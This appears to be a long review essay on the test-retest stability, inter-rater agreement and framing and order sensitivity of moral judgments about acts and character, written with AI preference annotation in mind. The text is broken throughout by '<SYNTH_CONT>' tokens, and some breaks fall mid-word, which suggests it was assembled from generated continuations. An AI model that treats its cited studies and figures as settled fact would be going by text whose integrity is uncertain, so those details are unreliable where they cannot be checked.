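Most retest figures for moral questionnaires also describe combined scores. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study that found retest correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 for the five scores, and another that found 0.46 to 0.75. For instruments that measure how people reason about moral problems, the correlations range from 0.44 for one interview to 0.72 for a written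 test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are no less stable than other moral judgments, though they admit that the scales and delays differ.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same dilemma experiment, offers a fairer comparison. It includes a new analysis of an older survey in which 127 people answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. For single statements, the average correlation for each of the five topics was between 0.68 and 0.73 after two and a half years, and between 0.73 and 0.83 over the following year. Between 13 and 20 percent of answers switched sides over the longer gap, and 10 to 15 percent over the shorter one. People therefore switched sides about as often on a dilemma after one week as on a general statement after a year or more.

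One reading is that general principles are much more stable than verdicts on cases. This would fit Luttrell and Togans (2021), who found in five longitudinal studies of 19 topics that people's attitudes were more stable when they saw those attitudes as moral. But annotators mostly give verdicts on cases. The other reading is that much of the instability is noise that appears as soon as someone has to answer again and doesn't grow much with time.

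### Changes of mind and noise

If an annotator changes a verdict after thinking about the response and finding a good reason, the second label is better than the first and should replace it. If the change is noise, the developer has no reason to prefer either label and should average them or collect more labels.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to tell reasoned changes from noise by bringing participants back for a third session, again after six to eight days, which left 241 people. They expected a change of mind based on reasons to last. But the odds that someone would change a rating in the third session were about three times as high if they had already changed it once, and the odds that they would reverse a verdict were about five times as high if they had already reversed it.

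Participants also took short tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and resistance to tempting wrong answers. None predicted who would change their ratings. The last two weakly predicted reversals, in opposite directions.

Finally, when asked, about 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind on at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. This group accounted for 16 to 17 percent of the changed ratings and 19 percent of the reversals, even though this counts all of their changes and not just the ones they could explain. They therefore changed their ratings about as often as everyone else did.

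This is decent evidence that most of the changes weren't reasoned, but each test has gaps. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people are often wrong about why they changed an answer. And someone who sees strong reasons on both sides may keep going back and forth without being careless, which would look like noise in the persistence test. The effect on training is much the same either way, because the label depends on which day the annotator saw the response.

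Judgments became somewhat more stable with repetition. In the thesis, the average correlation for the same 241 people was 0.67 between the first and second sessions and 0.74 between the second and third, so the improvement isn't due to less consistent people dropping out. Reversals fell only from 14 to 12 percent. People may have settled into a view, or they may have remembered more of their answers.

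Greater confidence explains little of the instability. If people had just become surer of their views by the second session, their ratings should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45 percent of the changes that stayed on the same side of the midpoint were in that direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that mood, tiredness and other irrelevant influences could be responsible, though they didn't measure any of these.

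### Choosing between kidney patients

Annotators usually compare two options and pick one rather than rate trolley problems. The task is the same in two studies by a group of researchers who want AI systems to reflect people's moral views about kidney transplants. Participants see two fictional patients and choose which should get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each pair listed a few features of each patient, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second after exclusions.

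In the second study, participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time for the three repeated pairs with an obvious winner, and 86 to 88 percent of the time for the three controversial pairs.

This measure makes people look more consistent than a comparison of two sessions would. Someone who chooses Patient A in 16 of 20 presentations counts as 80 percent stable, but two of those answers picked at random have a 34 percent chance of differing. Someone who answered all 20 by tossing a coin would have an average stability of nearly 60 percent. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers to the same controversial pair would differ a little under a fifth of the time. That rate is slightly higher than the 14 percent of verdicts reversed in the dilemmas, although the dilemma ratings had a midpoint for people who couldn't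 decide.

On one controversial pair, choices split 53 to 47 percent, but individuals made their usual choice 86 percent of the time. The split therefore came mainly from disagreement between people, and only partly from people changing their answers. A developer who saw only the pooled labels couldn't tell how much each contributed.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice on the controversial pairs (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for collecting preference data, because close calls are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. One approach is active learning, in which an algorithm selects the pair whose answer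 should be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that active learning still worked when answers were slightly noisy. When the simulated people changed their preferences drastically and the cases had many features, it did no better than choosing pairs at random, and sometimes worse.

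Boerstler and colleagues also examined how instability affects models of a person's preferences. They fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, on average. Some disagreement would occur even if people were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a participant who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of that participant agreed on 89 percent of pairs, so limited data could account for roughly half of the disagreement.

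Models of different people agreed on 73 percent of pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted each model in the within-person comparison to only one session. The extra data reduce random error in the models of different people, which makes them more likely to agree.

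*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study by many of the same researchers, analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and their answers were less stable on pairs that involved more trade-offs between the patients.

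The team then trained models to predict each person's choices. They grouped participants by how often their answers changed and how much the models fitted to their successive sessions differed. For one common type of model, trained on each person separately, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group.

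A gap like this is partly unavoidable. If someone has a settled preference but departs from it in 15 percent of answers, a model that had learned the preference perfectly would still have an error rate of 15 percent, because the answers used to test it contain the same lapses. The result shows that people who give unstable answers are harder to predict, but not that the instability caused the model to learn the wrong preferences.

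For people who were unstable on both measures, the model made more errors the more questions they had answered since the training session. The increase was clear in three of four tests. It is harder to attribute to constant noise, and suggests that some of their preferences were shifting.

Many participants with stable answers came to rely more heavily on whichever feature they considered most important. Whether the model should follow this shift depends on why it happened. The later answers are better if participants had worked out what they cared about, but they might instead have got tired of reading eight features per patient, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations using choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

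Both kidney studies asked who should get the kidney, so they measured act judgments. Some of the patients had a history of crime or heavy drinking, and participants' views of those patients' character may well have influenced the choice. But participants didn't rate the patients' character, so the data can't show whether character ratings would have been more stable than the choices.

### Rating the same person twice

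The retest evidence on character comes mainly from research on faces. In *Does a lack of perceptual expertise prevent participants from forming reliable first impressions...?*, Tsantani, Over and Cook (2023) ran two experiments with 400 British participants in total, half of them Black and half White. They saw 80 faces for one second each, rated them on a slider from −50 to 50, and rated them all again after a two-minute break.

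In the first experiment, raters judged how likeable each person was. The instructions described a likeable person as trustworthy, nice and friendly, so their ratings are fairly close to character judgments. The average test-retest correlation was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the ethnicity of the raters and the faces. In the second experiment, raters judged intelligence, which isn't a moral trait, and the averages were between 0.52 and 0.63.

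These numbers look similar to the 0.55 to 0.74 for the dilemmas, but the correlations measure different things. For each dilemma, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings across people, which shows whether the participants most opposed to the sacrifice in the first week were still the most opposed a week later. Tsantani and colleagues correlated each rater's two sets of ratings across faces, which shows whether the rater put the faces in roughly the same order both times. The figure for faces is closer to what a developer needs, since annotators rank responses. However, it depends on how much the faces vary. All of them had neutral expressions, and a set with broad smiles and scowls would probably have produced a higher correlation even if the raters were no more careful.

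The delay is a more serious problem. Raters may have remembered some of their first answers after two minutes, and their mood and surroundings had hardly any time to change. A week's delay would probably have lowered the correlations. (The team also replaced seven participants whose ratings were unusually inconsistent, which would have raised the averages slightly.)

Faces are a poor substitute for an assistant's responses. Tsantani and colleagues note that first impressions are typically inaccurate, so their participants were moderately consistent about something they had little means of knowing. Someone who reads a deceptive email drafted by an assistant has some relevant behavior to judge. Repeated ratings of acquaintances or of recorded behavior would be a better guide, provided the raters learned nothing new in between. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*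 had participants rate the same target's moral traits twice, but gave them new information before the second rating, so a change in the rating could be a sensible response to that information.

In studies of self-reported personality, people often describe themselves in much the same way months apart. This shows that they have a stable picture of themselves, and perhaps that they have stable traits. But they have known themselves all their lives, so their consistency doesn't show that a stranger who reads one paragraph would judge its writer equally honest on two different days.

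A search found no studies that retested both act and character judgments of the same scenarios. The available comparison is therefore unmatched, and it can't show whether one kind of judgment is more stable or the two are equally stable. At most, the face ratings count slightly against the idea that people have a steady sense of character, since the average correlation never exceeded 0.70, even after two minutes.

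Differences in how hard the cases are could hide or create a difference in stability between judgments of character and judgments of action. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the same people's answers to the same question were at least 99 percent stable on easy pairs and about 87 percent stable on controversial ones. If one study asked about character in easy cases and another asked about acts in hard ones, character judgments could look 12 points more stable even if the choice of question made no difference.

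## How far different raters agree

A developer who pools labels from several annotators needs to know how much the annotators disagree and why. The best evidence on agreement about character comes from people who rated someone they knew, while the evidence on acts comes mostly from strangers who read about a dispute.

### Friends, relatives and colleagues

In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) collected ratings of 173 people from 493 of their friends, relatives and colleagues. Helzer's retest of answers to dilemmas was a separate study. The people rated were students and members of the local community, and they nominated their own raters. The raters marked how accurately 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth", described the person, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The statements covered fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance,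 concern for doing the right thing, and morality in general.

Two outside raters of the same person agreed only weakly. Their scores for overall moral character correlated at 0.24, and the correlations for single traits ranged from 0.09 for honesty to 0.35 for temperance. Agreement between a person's self-rating and one outside rater was higher, at 0.36 for overall character. But annotators don't rate themselves, so the correlation between two outside raters is more relevant.

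The result for honesty is awkward because honesty is one of the traits a developer would most want to ask about. The short honesty scale doesn't explain the low correlation. Cronbach's alpha for the raters' honesty scores was 0.73, and correcting for that imprecision raises the correlation only to about 0.12.

The correlation between two raters was 0.36 for community members but 0.08 for students, which is indistinguishable from zero. Helzer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The students' raters gave answers near the top of the scale, perhaps because many were parents who wanted to be charitable. They also knew the students from different periods of life, so a parent and a college friend were partly describing different behavior. Character may also be less settled at that age.

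To find out what makes a quality hard to agree on, the team had five graduate students score each statement for how socially desirable the quality was and how well someone could judge it from behavior alone. Raters agreed less about desirable qualities (r = −0.24) and more about observable ones (r = 0.28). With only 41 statements, neither correlation is large enough to rule out chance. The most observable qualities were also the least desirable, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

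The pattern makes sense, though, because people can see whether a friend drinks too much but don't notice a friend's successful lie. An annotator who reads the bookkeeper's email is better placed to spot a lie, because the user's request shows what really happened and the text includes the false explanation.

### How many raters an average needs

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters. Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

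k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a target of 0.80, the developer needs 4(1 − r)/r raters. When r is 0.24, that is 4 × 0.76/0.24, or 12.7, which rounds up to 13.

| What people rated | Correlation between two raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall character, community members | 0.36 | 8 |
| Temperance | 0.35 | 8 |
| Overall character, everyone | 0.24 | 13 |
| Compassion | 0.22 | 15 |
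| Fairness | 0.20 | 16 |
| Honesty | 0.09 | 41 |
| Overall character, students | 0.08 | 46 |

These numbers are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for overall character runs from 0.13 to 0.36, so the number of raters needed could be anywhere from 8 to 27. For honesty the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.18, so at least 19 raters are needed, and possibly hundreds. The typical person in the study had two raters, and at r = 0.24 the average of two ratings has a reliability of only 0.39.

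The formula also treats every disagreement as an error, although some raters may disagree for good reasons.

### Liking, projection and private views

A halo effect could create false agreement about character, but only when the raters of one person share a liking that the raters of another person lack. If every rater likes the person they are rating equally well, all the scores rise together and the correlation stays the same, and if one friend likes the person but another doesn't, the halo makes their ratings disagree.

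Helzer and colleagues tested whether a halo effect explained the agreement by asking raters how much they liked the person and enjoyed spending time with them. They then recalculated agreement with liking held constant, which removes the part of the ratings that liking predicts. The correlation for overall character rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.28, and the one for honesty rose from 0.09 to 0.14. They concluded that a halo was not responsible for the agreement.

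This is decent evidence, but the test was probably weak. People tend to nominate raters who like them, and if almost everyone reports a lot of liking, holding it constant can't change much. Another of the team's results is also consistent with raters relying on a general impression. When they removed from each trait whatever the other five traits predicted, average agreement on a trait fell from 0.20 to 0.09. So on average, more than half of raters' agreement on a trait such as fairness was about how good the person was in general. That could be because good traits go together, or because raters form one opinion and apply it to everything.

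In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024) used two samples with 458 people in total to separate moral impressions into three parts: what people and their acquaintances both see, what only the people themselves see, and what only their acquaintances see. They found that impressions of moral character were "largely idiosyncratic" and strongly influenced by positivity.

That result is compatible with the halo test. A liking that only one rater has distorts that rater's scores and lowers agreement, which would explain why agreement rose a little once Helzer's team removed it. Unlike friends, annotators all read the same warm or chilly sentences and may well share a liking or dislike for them, so the halo test provides little evidence about annotation.

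The part of the impression that raters share seems to reflect something real about the person, since Pringle and colleagues found that people who scored higher on it tended to donate more money in a laboratory game.

Projection is another possible source of false agreement. If honest people make friends with honest people, and everyone assumes that their friends resemble them, then friends' ratings will match even if nobody has observed anything. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013) looked for this in pairs of people who knew each other well (*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*). Participants did project their own level of morality onto their friends, but agreement between self-ratings and friends' ratings remained moderately high after the team controlled for projection and real similarity. Both self-ratings and friends' ratings were also related to delinquency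 and misconduct at work.

Their agreement figures are higher than Helzer's. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* gives correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 from this study and an earlier one by some of the same researchers. These are for honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. But they compare a self-rating with a friend's rating, and those usually agree more than the ratings of two outside raters. For two outside raters, Westra cites a meta-analysis that found 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.44 for conscientiousness. Those traits are only partly moral, since the questionnaires also ask about things such as courtesy and whether other people like you.

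### Heroes of one party

Raters who know the same facts can still apply different standards. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to rate how far each of 40 influential 20th-century figures, from Mother Teresa to Adolf Hitler, was "a highly moral person", on a seven-point scale. One sample was 177 professors and the other was 222 members of the public.

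The team used a statistical model to estimate how strong liberals and strong conservatives would rate each historical figure. The two groups' estimated ratings correlated at 0.35 among professors and 0.76 among the public. The professors disagreed most about the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, then about Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The public may have agreed more because people who know less about a historical figure rely on the same popular image, but the study didn't test that.

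Frimer and colleagues also report that ratings at the political midpoint approached consensus, with intraclass correlations of 0.98 for professors and 0.99 for the public. These correlations are for averages over many raters. About 138 professors rated the typical figure, and an average over that many raters reaches 0.98 even if two individual raters correlate at only 0.26. A developer who buys three or five labels per response would get a much lower correlation.

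The most useful result for annotation comes from the preparatory study, in which a separate group of 100 professors rated how far each figure's actions had promoted or undermined care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The estimated ratings of strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at between 0.84 and 0.98. For example, both groups largely agreed on how far Reagan had promoted or undermined authority, even though they disagreed about whether this made him a good man.

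Different professors rated the same figures on different scales in the two studies, so the comparison is only partly matched. The questions about care or authority were also closer to descriptions than to act judgments, since nobody had to say whether any action was right. Still, the gap between 0.35 and 0.84 is large and suggests that political disagreement arises mainly when people have to turn a description into an overall verdict.

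People agree quite well about which traits a good person has. *What traits make someone morally exceptional?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports three studies by Fleeson and colleagues in which participants described the traits of people they considered immoral, average or morally exceptional. Participants broadly agreed that exceptional people have more empathy and a stronger moral identity. They disagreed about religiosity, loyalty, purity and respect for authority, and conservatives were more likely to count the last three as marks of exceptional goodness.

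Agreeing on a person's traits isn't enough to make annotators' labels match, because they also have to weigh the traits. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives an example in which Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho, but less pure and less respectful of authority. Even if two judges agree on all of this, one who cares only about compassion and fairness will rank Abigail as the better person, while one who counts all four traits may rank Chien-Ho higher.

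In Helzer and colleagues' data, people agreed no better about honesty, compassion or fairness than about overall character, even though asking about one named trait should remove disagreement about how much each trait counts. A narrower question probably helps only when raters can see the evidence needed to answer it.

### Verdicts on acts

Single raters don't agree very well about acts either. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Even with descriptions of the consequences, any two agreed on the preferable action only about two thirds of the time. Across all three, kappa was 0.32 for one set of decisions and about 0.36 for the other. The annotators seem to have used the two answers about equally often, so kappa can stand in for r. At these values, a developer would need eight or nine annotators to reach a reliability of 0.80.

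The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 when they judged what would benefit the person in the dilemma. As with the ratings of public figures, people agreed far better on a narrow question than on an overall moral verdict, but here the same raters judged the same texts on both questions. With only three annotators, the exact figures could easily be different for another group.

Much larger collections of verdicts come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers say who was at fault. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. It labeled a post controversial if between one third and two thirds of the weighted verdicts went against the person who wrote it.

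That definition allows for a lot of disagreement on posts that don't count as controversial. If a share d of commenters dissent from the majority, two commenters picked at random agree with probability

1 − 2d(1 − d)

If 10 percent of raters dissent on a post, two raters chosen at random agree 82 percent of the time. If just under a third dissent, the post would still count as settled, but two raters agree only about 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

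Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 of the forum's disputes. Raters were nearly unanimous on some disputes and almost evenly split on others. The team deliberately included many divisive posts, so the average agreement in their sample is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary conflicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and gives each one a consensus score from 0.5, an even split, to 1.0. It keeps every verdict, whereas earlier work typically kept only the majority verdict or the most upvoted one. A developer who keeps only the majority label can't distinguish a 51 percent majority from a unanimous verdict.

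Forum verdicts are also a poor measure of how often independent raters agree. People choose which posts to comment on, and they can read other comments first, which could influence their verdicts. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 2,159 people, participants who saw how the forum had split on a dispute changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that didn't see the split.

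A bigger problem is that the forum's question is partly about character. Commenters decide whether someone is "the asshole" based on one thing they did. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that this may push commenters towards judging the person. Their follow-up study found that the verdicts match ordinary moral judgments. But the match doesn't show that commenters are judging acts, because Kim and colleagues found that people often give much the same answer about the act and the person when the wording is broad. Forum verdicts are best treated as a mixture of both kinds of judgment.

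### Taste and noise

Raters may disagree because they are careless or because they have different values. A variance-component analysis can separate these causes, provided that each rater judges the same items at least twice. It divides the variation in ratings into parts:

- S, shared differences between responses, which all raters see
- L, differences in leniency, where one rater scores everything higher than another
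- T, private taste, where a rater consistently ranks particular responses higher or lower than other raters do
- E, noise that changes from one occasion to the next

Leniency doesn't matter when an annotator chooses between two responses, because it raises both scores equally. Leaving it out, the correlations are

between two raters: S / (S + T + E)

for one rater on two occasions: (S + T) / (S + T + E)

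Agreement between raters can therefore be equally low for opposite reasons. In an invented example, S is 3, T is 6 and E is 1 for a character question, while S is 3, T is 1 and E is 6 for an act question. Two raters' answers correlate at 0.3 on both questions, but the same rater's answers at two different times correlate at 0.9 on the character question and 0.4 on the act question.

The developer should respond differently in each case. Asking each annotator the same question four times and averaging the answers divides the noise variance by four. This would raise the correlation between two annotators from 0.30 to 0.55 on the act question, but only to 0.32 on the character question. To reduce the effect of private taste, the developer has to hire more annotators. Averaging single answers from five annotators gives a reliability of 0.68 on either question.

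A large T also raises the question of whether to average the ratings at all, which arithmetic can't settle. Averaging over noise recovers what the annotators think, but averaging over taste produces a compromise between people with different values, or the view of whichever group is larger. A developer might reasonably prefer to keep the groups separate.

In the kidney experiments, participants disagreed with each other about one pair of patients far more often than they disagreed with their own earlier answers, which is a clear case of taste. Nobody seems to have published this kind of analysis for act and character judgments of the same material. Kim and colleagues' public data don't allow it, because no participant rated the same version of a scenario twice.

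### Why 0.24 and 0.32 can't be compared

The correlation of 0.24 for overall character and the kappa of 0.32 for everyday dilemmas come from tasks too different for a comparison to show that people agree better about acts.

The people who rated character had known the person they rated for months or years, often in different settings. A colleague sees how someone treats clients, and a sister sees how that person treats their parents. If their ratings differ, both may be right about what they saw. A variance-component analysis would count this difference in evidence as private taste. Annotators all read the same text, so they don't have this source of disagreement and might agree about character much more than friends do.

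Other differences work in the opposite direction. Friends have far more evidence than an annotator with one response to read, and people agree more about someone they know well. Friends also talk to each other, which can make their opinions more similar. The character ratings combined 41 statements, which removes a good deal of noise, while each dilemma got a single verdict.

Agreement also depends on the range of cases. Raters judged most of the people in Helzer and colleagues' study to be rather good, with an average score of 4.15 out of 5, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation. Agreement would probably have looked much higher if the study had included a few convicted fraudsters. In annotation, a developer can likewise raise agreement on either question by choosing pairs with an obvious winner.

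### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

Examiners in medical training have long argued about a similar choice. When a trainee performs a procedure on a simulator, the examiner can tick off each correct step on a checklist, or use a global rating scale to rate the whole performance or broad parts of it. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both, with 1,819 trainees in total.

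Examiners agreed about equally well with either form. The pooled reliability between examiners was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same examiner completed both forms for the same performance. Research on moral judgment lacks this kind of matched comparison. However, an examiner who has just filled in one form may carry the impression over to the other. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.76, so the forms measured much the same thing.

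Global ratings did better on two other measures. Scores on the items within a form were more consistent with each other for global ratings (0.92) than for checklists (0.66), and a trainee's scores were also more consistent from one task to the next (0.80 against 0.69). Ilgen and colleagues suspect that checklist scores varied more between tasks partly because each task had its own checklist, while all the tasks usually shared one global scale. A developer would face the same trade-off, since a list of specific questions about a misleading email would not work for a request about medication.

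This evidence is about rating formats, not morality. Nearly all the tasks were technical, most of the examiners were doctors, and many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experienced trainees, which makes agreement easier. A global rating of someone's surgery isn't a judgment of character, and many of the global scales described specific behavior for each score. The review is still evidence that an overall impression need not be less reliable than a checklist. Global ratings were more consistent across items and tasks, but examiners using them didn't agree with each other any better.

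### Whether there is any character to agree about

Situationists are psychologists and philosophers who doubt that people have moral character in the ordinary sense. Their position goes back to a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May gave children chances to be dishonest in different settings. Helzer and colleagues recount that a child who cheated on a test was only modestly more likely to cheat at a game. Later experiments showed that small changes in a situation could strongly affect whether people helped or harmed others. The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman concluded that broad traits such as honesty are largely a fiction.

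If they are right, a character judgment attributes to someone a trait that most people don't have. Annotators could still agree that a person has the trait, even if the person doesn't.

One reply is that powerful situations and stable differences between people can coexist. A strict teacher may halve cheating in a class, and the children who cheated more than their classmates before may still do so. Another reply comes from Gordon Allport, a founder of personality psychology, who argued in 1937 that if observers with different prejudices describe someone in the same way, something in the person must make them do so. Helzer and colleagues apply this argument to agreement between raters about moral traits. Because their raters had seen each person in different parts of life, even modest agreement suggests that some behavior carries over from one part to another.

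Westra uses the same evidence against the philosopher Christian Miller, who accepts that people have stable traits but thinks most of these are morally mixed and fit neither the virtues nor the vices we have words for. Westra compares people in this situation to doctors who know only two rare viruses while a third that shares symptoms with both is spreading. The doctors would keep giving the same patient different diagnoses. If Miller were right, friends should likewise disagree constantly about who is kind or cruel, and Westra argues that they don't.

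Shared stereotypes could also produce agreement, for instance if everyone assumed that women are kind and men are brave. Westra replies that agreement increases as people get to know someone, which stereotypes alone wouldn't explain. Other people's ratings of someone's honesty-humility also predict how fairly that person divides money in experiments.

These replies refute the claim that character judgments track nothing, but they don't show that the judgments track very much. Westra relies partly on Helzer and colleagues' finding that two raters largely agree about a person's profile (which traits are stronger and which are weaker), with an average correlation of 0.66. But raters gave nearly everyone higher marks for compassion than for temperance, so the profiles of two strangers would also match fairly well. After the team subtracted the average profile, agreement fell to 0.30, and among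 students it was too low to distinguish from chance.

Westra also points out that the experiments on helping mostly tested how people treat strangers, whereas we usually judge our friends by how they treat us and each other. This may help defend everyday judgments of character, but it offers less support for annotators' judgments, because annotators see one exchange and have no history with the writer.

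Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a kind of moral character that could exist even if situationism were true. Overall goodness could work like socioeconomic status, which sums up someone's income, education and occupation without being a hidden cause of any of them. Someone's goodness would be the total of their good and bad conduct, whether or not the parts are correlated. But such a total doesn't allow an observer to predict one part from another. An annotator could correctly label a response honest, and the label would still be of little use in predicting how the same assistant will answer the next request.

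## How wording, order and irrelevant cues shift each judgment

Retests and measures of agreement can't reveal a shared bias, so researchers look for one by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the judgment changes. They have done this many times for judgments of acts. The evidence on character is harder to interpret, partly because it is less obvious which details are irrelevant.

### Lives saved and lives lost

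The standard example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs. One group reads that the first program will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group reads about the same programs in terms of deaths, so the first program means that 400 people will die. In the original experiment, 72 percent of the first group chose the certain option, but only 22 percent of the second group did.

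McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was d = 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) when each person saw only one version.

This means that the average judgments under the two wordings differed by half a standard deviation. If opinion is evenly balanced overall between two options, about 60 percent of people would choose the certain option under one wording and 40 percent under the other. By the same conversion, the famous original disease result is a d of about 1.4, which is much larger than the typical effect.

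Pooling labels by majority vote makes the wording matter more. Suppose each annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing an option under one wording and a 40 percent chance under the other. A majority of five annotators will then choose it 68 percent of the time under the first wording and 32 percent under the second. With 25 annotators, the figures are 85 and 15 percent.

The true average is probably below 0.50. In McDonald and colleagues' data, small experiments tended to report larger effects, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The team corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing results until the set is symmetrical around its average. Adding 93 of them reduced the estimate to 0.22, or about 54 percent against 46 in the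 example above. The correction is partly guesswork, since small experiments can find larger effects for other reasons, such as using more dramatic scenarios.

The effect was somewhat larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for other scenarios (0.46). McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students (0.52) and other participants (0.46), and online and in-person experiments both averaged 0.50. The effect also didn't differ significantly between scenarios that put lives at risk (0.51) and those that did not (0.43), although only 25 of the results came from the second kind, which is much closer to what annotators usually read.

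The results also varied widely between experiments. Given the team's estimate of that variation, the true effect in a particular experiment could easily be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.1. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, which tested framing in the classic trolley dilemma with 1,040 participants, reports no significant difference in their choices. A developer therefore has to test the wordings it plans to use.

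### One person, two wordings

Experiments that show each person only one wording can't establish how many people the wording affects. If 60 percent choose an option under one wording and 40 percent under the other, at least 20 percent of people would answer differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 100 percent, if 60 percent would choose the option only under the first wording and the other 40 percent only under the second. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier review for using gaps like this to conclude that about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes.

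To count the people affected, researchers have to give the same person both versions. Nineteen of the articles in the meta-analysis did so, and their average effect was 0.67. This can't be compared directly with 0.50 because the two figures have different denominators. When separate groups see the two versions, researchers divide the difference in average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. If a change of wording moves ratings by one point and that standard deviation is 2, d is 0.50. When the same people see both versions, researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that is 1.5, the same one-point shift gives a d of 0.67.

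In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Experiments of this kind need a control group that sees the same wording twice, because people sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In the same researchers' later retest, 14 percent of verdicts on dilemmas reversed within a week. If 20 percent reversed in an experiment with a new wording and the same delay, the wording might account for only about 6 of those 20 points.

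The same problem affects a more recent result. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings differed in 62 percent of pairs, but the average difference was only about one point. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed their ratings by almost as much, on average, when they rated an identical dilemma again a week later on a seven-point scale. The week's delay makes the comparison rough, but it suggests that a good part of the inconsistency could be noise.

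Participants in *Fallible but improvable* could then revise their answers. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23 percent among those who saw the cases separately again, and by 38 percent among those who saw both cases of each pair on one screen. A third group also had to say whether their first answers were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48 percent, but the difference from the second group could be due to chance.

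A developer could use this by showing annotators two descriptions of the same case together. But some people may make their answers match because the layout hints that they should, and two matching answers can both be wrong. The developer could also have someone else check each annotator's answers for contradictions. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues found that people recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments better than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, 2025).

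### Earlier cases affect later ones

Annotators judge many responses in a row, so order may affect their judgments more than the wording of any one case does. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) gave 50 people five versions of a dilemma in which a man can save three railroad workers from a runaway train by causing a stranger's death. The versions ranged from the one people accept most readily, in which he presses a switch that redirects the train, to the one they accept least, in which he pushes someone off a bridge. Half the participants saw the versions in that order, and the other half saw them in reverse.

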